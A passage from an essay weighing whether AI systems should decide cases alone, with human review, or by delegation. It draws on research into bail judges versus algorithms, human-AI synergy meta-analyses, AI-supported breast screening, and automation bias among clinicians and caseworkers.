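With the extended line, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, with a standard error of 14 points. Under a more cautious method, which extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90% figure when the *Review of Economic Studies* published the paper in 2025.

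The 10% of judges weaken the case for removing people altogether. Luck alone doesn't explain their results, because judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half fairly well. They appear to have used relevant facts that the score left out. In a survey, they gave more weight than their colleagues to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and less to demographic factors such as race.

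Supporters of automation can reply that a court wouldn't know which judges to trust. Experience, politics and a law degree made no detectable difference, although former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. Even with about 600 cases per judge, most individual estimates were too imprecise to rely on. But this is a reason to collect better records, so that a court could allow overrides only from judges who have proven themselves. That seems a better response to the evidence than ignoring all judges, including the good ones.

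The judges also had little chance to learn anything new, because they generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The study is therefore strong evidence against quick file review, but much weaker evidence against review by a caseworker who has time to call and ask for more information.

### A different answer on a different shift

Reviewers also disagree with one another. After adjusting for the shift, Angelova and colleagues found that some judges released just over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%. Since the judges saw similar defendants, whether a defendant was released depended partly on which judge was on duty.

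The same judge's decisions can also change over time. The less accurate judges became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

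A recommendation can influence judges separately from the prediction it is based on. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences a judge faces for a decision, for instance by giving the judge something to point to if the decision goes wrong.

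A fixed system would at least treat two identical defendants the same way. This consistency has some value, but an AI can also be consistently wrong, for example by refusing every carer.

### What people would still do

Under this position, people would still set objectives, audit samples, hear appeals and be able to stop the system. Where the law allows, they would lose the power to change individual decisions before those decisions take effect.

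The bail study shows why people should set the objectives. Accurate predictions can identify the defendants least likely to reoffend, but people must still decide how much risk the public should bear to keep someone out of jail, and therefore how many defendants to release. In the benefits office, the council could decide how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment, and the AI would apply that choice to every claim.

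Appeals would still let the carer explain about her lost job, though she might need a provisional payment while she waited.

An AI that decides alone would be harder to audit in one respect. Kleinberg, Angelova and their colleagues could estimate unseen outcomes only because some judges released people whom others would have jailed. A single AI applies the same rule to everybody, so the benefits office would have to investigate some refusals at random, and a court would have to release some defendants against the algorithm's advice, to find out whether the system was too strict.

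Some evidence favours letting the AI decide alone only when it is confident. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) that this worked best, with people deciding the uncertain cases. They estimate, however, that this approach would barely improve on full automation with a leading model from mid-2026.

### Goals the score leaves out

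A manager might hire a fast worker knowing she will leave the job early. A judge might accept a slightly higher risk of rearrest to avoid jailing more people of one race. If so, they aren't making mistakes, and an algorithm that beats them on job tenure or rearrests isn't necessarily making better decisions, because they weren't aiming only for those outcomes.

The field studies tested some of these possibilities. Hoffman and colleagues had hourly output for about a quarter of the workers, and found no sign that managers who overruled the test hired more productive people. Angelova and colleagues remeasured misconduct by counting missed court dates, new arrests and violent new arrests separately, then weighted each kind by its cost to society. With this weighting, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. About a third of judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm, but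 these tended to be the more accurate judges, so the others were not giving up accuracy for fairness.

Bail is an unusually favourable case for this reply, because the law there lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues point out that judges may pursue several aims at once in sentencing, while an algorithm may predict only one. Deciding whether a claimant's hardship is exceptional looks more like sentencing.

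Supporters say that an organisation should state its other goals and build them into the system, and that a goal nobody is willing to write down may be a prejudice. This argument is convincing for racial gaps, which an office can measure and limit, but less so for mercy, which often depends on circumstances that nobody thought to list. Where people can't say in advance what would count as a good decision, nobody can show that the AI is more accurate, so the case for letting it decide alone doesn't apply.

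### One flaw in every decision

Fifty caseworkers misread tax records in different ways, so a carer refused by one might be approved by another. If the AI misreads those records, it refuses every carer in the same position, and refuses her again when she reapplies. If ten other councils have bought the same system, it will also refuse her if she moves to one of them.

The damage depends on how long the flaw lasts. In the first invented example, the AI made 600 fewer errors a month than caseworkers alone. Suppose the March update adds 900 wrongful refusals a month. If the office stops it after one month, it has lost six weeks of the AI's usual benefit. If nobody notices for six months, the 5,400 extra errors will take nine months of normal running to offset. Even then, only the totals balance, because the carers bear the losses and other claimants get most of the benefit.

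Supporters reply that people share flaws too. The less accurate judges tended to give too much weight to an out-of-state address, and one bad training manual can mislead all fifty caseworkers. Supporters also argue that a flaw in software is easier to repair. Once the office finds the flaw, it can fix the system, rerun every claim since March and pay the people it wrongly refused. Changing fifty people's habits takes longer, and their old decisions can't be rerun.

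Both replies are right, but the second depends on someone finding the flaw. Supporters can fairly say that Michigan's MIDAS never met their condition, because it was less accurate than the process that included people. But the state learned this from an audit done after the system had accused people of fraud. An organisation that removes reviewers therefore needs proof of accuracy, broken down by group, before launch and after every update, and somebody with the authority to act on bad results. In practice, the fourth position requires most of the same organisational checks as the third.

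### When conditions change

The bail data stop in March 2020, when the pandemic ended in-person interviews and the city temporarily stopped using its algorithm. The finding about the 90% comes from ordinary years, so the study does not show how the judges and the score would have compared during the lockdowns.

Supporters can point out that officials dealt with the change by switching the system off, without relying on judges to override it case by case. But the city still had about 60 judges who decided bail cases every week. A benefits office that had automated all its claims would have no staff who regularly decided them, so if it suspended the AI, 10,000 claims a month would go undecided.

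The office could keep some caseworkers in practice by giving them 500 randomly chosen claims a month to decide without the AI. At 84% accuracy instead of 90%, they would make 30 more errors a month than the AI, which is a modest increase. Two caseworkers could handle these claims at 20 minutes each. They couldn't take over the other 9,500, so the office would still need provisional payments if the AI were suspended for a long time. But the office could keep comparing the caseworkers with the AI, provided it investigated enough claims from both groups to learn the right answers. If the caseworkers became more accurate than the AI, the office would no longer have grounds for letting the AI decide alone.

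## Do people and AI together outperform the better of the two?

A benefits office that lets either its caseworkers or its AI decide, whichever is more accurate, gives up the chance that the two would be more accurate together. If such gains are common, letting the AI decide everything will cause avoidable errors, but if they are rare, so will giving caseworkers the final say whenever the AI is more accurate.

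### One scale for 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Many tested several conditions or outcomes, so the experiments supplied 370 comparisons.

Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality. To put them all on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used a statistic called Hedges' g:

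g = (average score together − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation of the scores.

The standard deviation describes how far individual scores typically lie from the average. A further correction shrinks g slightly, but it matters only in small experiments.

Suppose the office's caseworkers take a test of 100 old claims. They average 84 right alone and 87 right when they see the AI's output, with a standard deviation of 5. Augmentation is measured against people alone, so g is (87 − 84) / 5 = 0.6. Synergy is measured against whichever of the two did better alone. If the AI alone gets 90 right, g is (87 − 90) / 5 = −0.6. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

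The real experiments followed the same pattern. On average, people with an AI did clearly better than people alone (an augmentation effect of 0.64) but somewhat worse than whichever of the two did better alone (a synergy effect of −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the outcomes the researchers measured, using only the stronger of the two would have been better on average.

The baseline may be slightly too high, because the better of two noisy results is often partly due to luck. This bias matters most when people and the AI are about equally good. The average also combines very different results. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the synergy effects, so the average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular office.

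### Hotel reviews and birds

Much of the variation depends on whether people or the AI perform better alone. The synergy effect averaged +0.46 where people outperformed the AI and −0.54 where the AI outperformed people.

One research team in the meta-analysis gave people several tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
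| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People's overrides of the AI added a net 4 errors per 100 cases on the hotel reviews but removed a net 17 per 100 on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding whether the AI is wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

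An office is most likely to buy an AI that is more accurate than its staff, and staff overrides tend to do harm in that case. The office may not notice the harm, because such an AI also helps staff the most. The augmentation effect averaged 0.74 in these experiments, so a manager who only compares this year's error rate with last year's will see a large improvement.

In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the AI only assisted a person, who made the final decision after seeing its output. Only three experiments tested delegation, in which people and the AI were assigned separate parts of the task in advance. Their average synergy effect was 0.22, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. The meta-analysis therefore gives an office good reason to doubt assistance but almost no information about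 delegation.

Combining people and AI also worked less well for decisions than for creative work. About 85% of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of options, and their synergy effect averaged −0.27. Tasks such as writing or making images averaged +0.19. That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work is easier to divide, with a person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine detail. The work of approving or refusing a claim isn't divided this way unless someone designs the process to do so.

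Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no detectable difference to synergy. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same 370 comparisons and suggested that explanations could help if people also find out whether each decision was right. The experiments differed in many other ways, so this needs a direct test. Such feedback would be hard to arrange in a benefits office, where caseworkers seldom learn that they wrongly refused someone.

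### Newer AI, similar results

The search for these experiments ended in mid-2023, when few published studies covered systems like ChatGPT. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since examined 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (an augmentation effect of 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (a synergy effect of −0.35, with a confidence interval of −0.52 to −0.18).

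Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, about 9%, included the AI working alone. The others can show that people did better with the AI, but not whether people and AI together did better than the AI alone. The synergy estimate comes from 54 experiments, and it shrinks but stays negative, at −0.20, without eight outliers.

Both effects were larger in experiments where people and the AI handled different parts of the task. This time, explanations were also associated with greater augmentation, but not with greater synergy. These findings come from comparisons between experiments, with no correction for the number of features examined, so they are more useful as ideas for new experiments than as design rules.

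AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers and extracting their results. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second AI from a different developer agreed with 83% of the final decisions on which papers to include and found no wrong figures in its sample. I would not put much weight on the exact size of the effects, but their direction matches the earlier meta-analysis, which people compiled by hand.

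### Five ways to share one task

Experiments in a meta-analysis differ in their participants, tasks and AI systems, and in how people and AI share decisions. Agarwal and colleagues held the first three constant in their fact-checking experiment and varied only the last.

Online participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment began in July 2024, but it had no web access. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted its probabilities to make them well calibrated. About 65% of the statements were true, and the AI alone would have classified 73.3% correctly.

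In the first stage, 1,501 participants saw the AI's probability for every statement. This allowed the researchers to estimate a function, V(x), which is the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing that the AI gives it probability x of being true. Following the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The first-stage estimates at four values of x show who does better where:

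| AI's probability that the statement is true | Following the AI | V(x): person who sees the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it gave a probability between about 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they would have been right more often by copying it.

V(x) can also predict the results of untried arrangements if a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. For example, someone who sees "57%" should be equally accurate whether it refers to one statement or is the average for a group. If that holds, an office could estimate V(x) from past claims where caseworkers saw the AI's confidence and the right answer is known. It could then compare many arrangements without running an experiment on each.

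Agarwal and colleagues tested this in a second stage by having new participants make 80,000 judgements under five arrangements. For the two arrangements that used automation, the table gives the combined accuracy of the AI's and participants' decisions.

| Who decides | What participants see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | Only that 65% of all statements are true | 68.9% |
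| People decide everything | AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three probabilities, for likely false, uncertain or likely true | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | Only that 57% of the statements they receive are true | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | AI's exact probability | 74.9% |

Seeing the AI's probabilities raised people's accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. This was augmentation but not synergy, because the AI alone was still about one percentage point more accurate. Delegation, with the AI deciding the cases it was confident about and the same participants deciding the rest, did achieve synergy. It beat full automation by 1.6 points, a small but statistically clear gain.

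Participants who received only the uncertain statements gained just 0.2 points from seeing the AI's probability, a difference that could easily be chance. This isn't surprising, because a probability near 50% gives a person very little information. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best possible rule for combining the AI's probabilities with participants' own would reach 75.3%, barely above delegation.

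Delegation also saved time. Participants spent about 45 seconds per statement when they decided every statement with the AI's help. Under the best arrangement, the average fell to 20 seconds, counting automated statements as zero seconds.

The first-stage predictions were all within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for participants without the AI. They did better than predicted, probably because statements on which the AI was confident were also a little easier for people. V(x) is therefore a useful approximation, at least for this task.

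### Why people under-used the AI

Participants ignored good advice mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, rather than because they trusted the AI too little. Statements they called certainly false were true 29% of the time, and statements they called certainly true were false 16% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting participants to give the AI's advice its proper weight would add only 0.1.

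People also made less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. But the effect on the quality of their own judgement was modest.

An earlier experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and other colleagues, published in 2023, found the opposite bias in professional radiologists, who assessed the same cases with and without AI assistance. They judged the strength of their own evidence fairly well but gave far too little weight to the AI's.

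We can compare the two experiments using a simple model of how people update their beliefs. The model converts each probability p into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), multiplies the AI's log odds by one weight and the person's own by another, then adds the results. If the two sources are independent and the starting odds are even, both weights should be 1. The table shows the estimated weights and what an 80% probability from each source would become if it were the only evidence.

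| | Weight on the AI | AI's 80% becomes | Weight on own evidence | Own 80% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 59% | 0.87 | 77% |
| Online fact-checkers | 0.8 | 75% | 1.6 | 90% |

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to advice. Two experiments on different tasks can't establish that, but an office should still find out which problem its caseworkers have before it trains them. Seeing how accurate the AI is would help caseworkers who distrust it, as the radiologists did, while those who overestimate themselves, like the fact-checkers, need to see how often they are wrong.

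### A stronger AI leaves less to add

By mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with web access could correctly classify 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. Agarwal and colleagues combined its probabilities with their first-stage estimate of V(x) to predict how well people would work with it.

The best arrangement would still send people 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% when the AI was GPT-4o. But it would improve on full automation by only 0.4 points, down from 2.3 points with GPT-4o in the same calculation. People were only slightly more accurate than the AI on most of the statements they would receive.

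If people decided every statement after seeing Sol's probability, they would get about 83% right. That is about 14 points better than the unassisted participants, but more than 3 points worse than Sol alone. An organisation that never tested Sol alone would see only the 14-point improvement.

These are predictions, because no participants worked with Sol. They assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024. In that experiment, people could search the web and GPT-4o couldn't, so some of what they added may have been facts that Sol can look up. If so, even 0.4 points is too high. A difference of 0.4 points is also too small to mean much, given the mistakes in the answer key. When Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, they attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels.

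### Breast screening with one radiologist or two

The most impressive real-world result comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in Swedish breast cancer screening. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

The score therefore determined how many people looked at an examination, but at least one person always did. The AI never cleared a woman or recalled her for further tests by itself. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the radiologists saw the risk score for every examination. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the images unmarked, then looked at any suspicious areas the software had marked. They were told to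 recall women in the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last one, after screening has missed them. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for about 106,000 women:

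| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did about 44% less reading in the AI group. That would be valuable to a service short of radiologists even if the AI improved nothing else.

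The trial reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers, although the announcement's headline was about fewer missed cancers. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate with AI could be anywhere from about a third lower to nearly a fifth higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for less reading, and the trial narrowly met that standard.

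The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer, but it needs careful interpretation. Going by the published figures, screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening round might have found some of the additional cancers, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others might never have caused harm. Lång and colleagues raised this possibility after an interim analysis of 80,000 women, which found 60 in situ cancers (those that have not spread into surrounding tissue) in the AI group and 38 in the other. Later screening rounds should help show how many of the additional cancers mattered.

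### What the trial could not compare

In the MASAI trial, radiologists with this AI did at least as well as two radiologists without it, which is augmentation. The trial cannot show synergy, because we don't know how the AI would have done alone. It had no group in which the AI decided by itself, and the software did not analyse images from the group screened without it.

The interim figures are slight evidence that the radiologists added something beyond the AI's score. Of the 39,996 women in the AI group at that point, 2,875 had a score of 10, and they accounted for 208 of the 244 cancers found. If the AI had recalled everyone with that score, it would have recalled more than three times as many women as the radiologists did (861) and still missed the other 36 cancers. The radiologists also recalled some women because of symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump.

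This comparison is biased in the radiologists' favour, though, because it counts only cancers they found. If the AI gave a high score to a woman they wrongly cleared, her cancer is missing from the 208. An AI might also do better with a different recall rule than a cut-off at 10.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, included an AI-alone comparison. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), and one radiologist with the AI found 1.04 times as many (1.00 to 1.09). These intervals overlap. The comparison also needs to count how many healthy women were recalled, because a second reader can raise detection simply by recalling more women. The results are compatible with synergy but don't establish it.

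### How the results fit together

The meta-analyses and MASAI seem to disagree mainly because they used different baselines. MASAI compared AI-supported radiologists with radiologists working without AI, and the meta-analyses also find that AI helps in that kind of comparison. Their negative result appears only when the comparison includes the AI working alone, which MASAI did not test.

In the fact-checking experiment, the result depended on how people and AI were combined. With one AI and one pool of participants, assistance did slightly worse than the AI alone, and delegation did better. The meta-analyses mostly cover assistance, so they don't rule out synergy under a good routing rule. This supports the case for learning where each is more accurate, although the measured gain was under two points and the estimate for Sol is close to zero.

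People can have more to add to a better AI when they have evidence of their own. A radiologist may hear about a lump, or a caseworker about a lost job, whereas the fact-checkers could consult much the same public sources as Sol.

Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that people may be worth including even when the AI is more accurate overall, if they prevent rare but very serious mistakes. An office can make that argument only if it has counted those mistakes separately.

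### What would settle the question for one task

To find out whether its caseworkers and AI do better together than either does alone, the benefits office would need to compare at least four arrangements on similar claims: caseworkers alone, the AI alone, caseworkers who see the AI's output, and a routing rule. It should randomly assign claims to the three arrangements that involve people. The AI alone doesn't need a separate group because it can run in the background on every claim.

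The routing rule needs a real test, not an estimate based on how caseworkers in the first group did on the uncertain claims. Caseworkers who receive only difficult claims may take more care, or tire sooner, than those who see a normal mixture. Caseworkers in every group should also have their usual deadlines and be free to ring claimants.

An independent team would investigate a random sample of approvals and refusals from each group to establish the right answers. Detecting a small difference takes many investigations. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of claims and the office hopes that routing will raise this to 92%. With separate random samples, the office would need to investigate about 3,200 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. For a rise to 91%, it would need about 13,500 in each group. Comparing the AI's silent decision with the actual decision on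 the same claims can reduce these numbers, but an office that tests 200 claims will learn very little about a two-point difference.

Before starting, the office should decide which errors matter most and how much extra harm, if any, it would accept for a given saving in work. MASAI's 20% margin was such a choice. The office should then report wrongful refusals, wrongful payments, staff time and results for groups such as carers, as well as total accuracy. Ordinary claims may contain too few AI errors to measure how often caseworkers catch them, so the separate test with known errors would still be useful.

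An existing trial can sometimes supply part of the missing comparison. Lång and colleagues planned to store MASAI's mammograms so that researchers could run newer software on them. Researchers could estimate how well an AI performs alone by running it on the images from the group without AI support and checking its results against two years of follow-up. But if the AI flagged a woman whom both radiologists had cleared, and no cancer appeared within two years, they wouldn't know whether it had raised a false alarm or found a slow-growing cancer early.

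## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

In the first invented example, caseworkers corrected 400 of the AI's 1,000 errors, a catch rate of 40%, and overturned about 8% of its correct decisions. If the office relies on caseworkers as a safeguard, the catch rate matters most, because caseworkers approved the other 600 wrong decisions.

### Why checking is hard

The objection to having people check a machine that outperforms them is much older than Green's paper. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a paper about people who run automated industrial plants. She argued that designers automate because they think human operators are unreliable, but leave the operators whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. The operators have to watch for faults, which people do badly when little happens for long stretches. They also have to take over when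 the machine fails, which takes more skill than routine running, and they are out of practice because the machine does the routine work.

A caseworker has the same problem when the AI's errors are rare. Suppose he objects to 80% of the AI's wrong decisions and 10% of its correct ones.

| AI is right on | Errors in 1,000 claims | Errors he catches | Correct decisions he overturns |
|---|---|---|---|
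| 90% | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| 98% | 20 | 16 | 98 |

The reviewer is just as careful with the more accurate AI, but six in seven of his objections to it are mistaken. If he finds out how his objections turned out, he will probably make fewer of them and catch a smaller share of the AI's mistakes. Some deference to a system that is nearly always right is therefore reasonable, which makes it hard to remove through training.

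The AI's answer also affects how he reads the evidence. If he sees "refuse, 70%" before he opens the carer's file, the £500 gap looks like confirmation, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on chatbots in infectious-disease medicine, quotes Linda Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they have. Checking also takes more effort, since he can accept the refusal with one click but ringing the carer might take 15 minutes.

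*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. In a commission error, someone follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. For example, a caseworker makes an omission error if he misses a disability supplement that the AI never mentioned. Omission errors may be harder to catch because there is no output to disagree with.

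### Physicians and planted errors

Researchers usually measure how well reviewers catch an AI's mistakes by planting errors. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms using suggestions they were told came from an AI. The researchers had chosen the suggestions and made some wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so wrong suggestions misled them too, but less often. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats results from simulated reading experiments as preliminary evidence that needs further testing.

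In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate an AI's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations.

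Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant belonged to then scored the answers.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −11.6 points | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
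| Accuracy of first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −14.4 points | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The effect has the same direction in the raw and adjusted differences. The adjusted differences are larger and come from a statistical model, so the size of the effect depends partly on that model.

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If all six cases were equally hard and both groups did equally well on those three, first-choice accuracy on the flawed cases was about 62%, compared with 90% for physicians who had good advice. Most answers were therefore still correct, but the 62% doesn't measure how often physicians caught the errors, because some never saw the advice. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

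It is hard to say whether physicians would do better or worse in a real clinic. In the study, they had more than 12 minutes per case, which is generous, and half the recommendations were wrong, so a suspicious participant had many chances to notice the errors. In a clinic with a good AI, errors would be rarer and physicians would have less time to catch them.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial may show the effect of wrong information in general, since a senior colleague might mislead a physician just as easily. The trial can't separate the two explanations because both groups received ChatGPT's advice. A third group could receive the same flawed text presented as a colleague's opinion. If its scores also fell by 14 points, the problem would be anchoring on any advice, whereas a smaller fall would leave a difference that was specific to AI. A fourth group with no advice would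 show whether flawed AI advice is worse than none.

If any wrong suggestion misleads people, whether or not it comes from an AI, warning caseworkers about AI will do little. The office would do better to withhold the AI's suggestion until caseworkers have formed their own view. The AI's mistakes would be no less dangerous, because one AI can mislead every caseworker in the building.

### Discrimination that one file cannot reveal

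Discrimination by an AI is harder to see than a planted misdiagnosis, which someone who knows enough medicine can spot. In the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany followed a discriminatory generic AI as often as a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

People followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. They may have rejected some advice from each, but an effective check would require them to reject the discriminatory advice more often. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not nationality bias, and the people receiving its recommendations did not remove the bias that remained.

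More attentive reviewers might not have done much better. Someone who sees one application at a time can't easily tell whether the AI would have recommended an otherwise identical man. The carer's refusal also looks reasonable on its own, because the two income figures differ. The pattern appears only when somebody compares refusal rates for hundreds of carers and other claimants, which is a job for the office's quality team.

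Seeing the pattern might not be enough either, because participants tended to put their company's interests first. In interviews and workshops, they also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing it and showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Both seem sensible, but the experiment compared two kinds of AI and didn't test either remedy.

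### Does skill fade?

Some recent evidence supports Bainbridge's warning about lost practice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. The doctors had begun using software that marks possible growths on the screen, but the study compared only examinations performed without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before the software was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

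A drop of six percentage points is worrying, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison with no randomisation. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the clinics may have been busier. Sánchez classes before-and-after results as hypothesis-generating for this reason.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used similar software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of the 5,013 examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

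| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues detected no loss or gain of skill in either group once the software was taken away.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%. The software had also made no measurable difference to their detection rate, so they may never have depended on it. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, and every doctor went through the periods in the same order.

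Neither study measured whether doctors noticed the software's mistakes, but both are relevant because a doctor who can no longer find a growth unaided is unlikely to notice when the software misses one. The benefits office could keep its caseworkers in practice by giving them some claims to decide without the AI. This would be a fairly inexpensive way to guard against a loss of skill, though the size of that risk is unknown.

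### Explanations can persuade as well as inform

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether showing people why an AI reached its answer helps them catch its errors. *Nature Medicine* published their preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, under a new title in August 2026. The researchers asked 623 members of the public whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, of which the AI got ten right and two wrong.

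Everyone saw the AI's prediction, but the researchers randomly varied what came with it. The table shows how much people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, with the AI's help.

| What accompanied the prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of the important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images with the same label | +10.9 | −17.0 |
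| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether or not it was right. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations seldom included invented symptoms. More often they cited a real criterion, such as an irregular border, for a mole that showed it only faintly or in part, and someone without medical training couldn't tell such a mole from one that clearly met the criterion.

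The office may still have reason to keep explanations, even though they can lower the share of AI errors that reviewers catch. At these rates, written explanations lead to more correct answers overall than a confidence figure alone whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, and this one was right 83% of the time. The lower catch rate is a concern if the office relies on reviewers to stop rare but disastrous errors. If it cares only about total accuracy, it may do better still without reviewers, since participants with the AI averaged 75.8%, well below the AI alone.

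Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the clinicians caught the AI's errors, but the figures don't quite establish that. Without the AI, the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would get the same score without having caught the error.

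A comparison with 320 medical students provides better evidence for the value of expertise. The students did the same task and deferred to the AI more than the physicians did.

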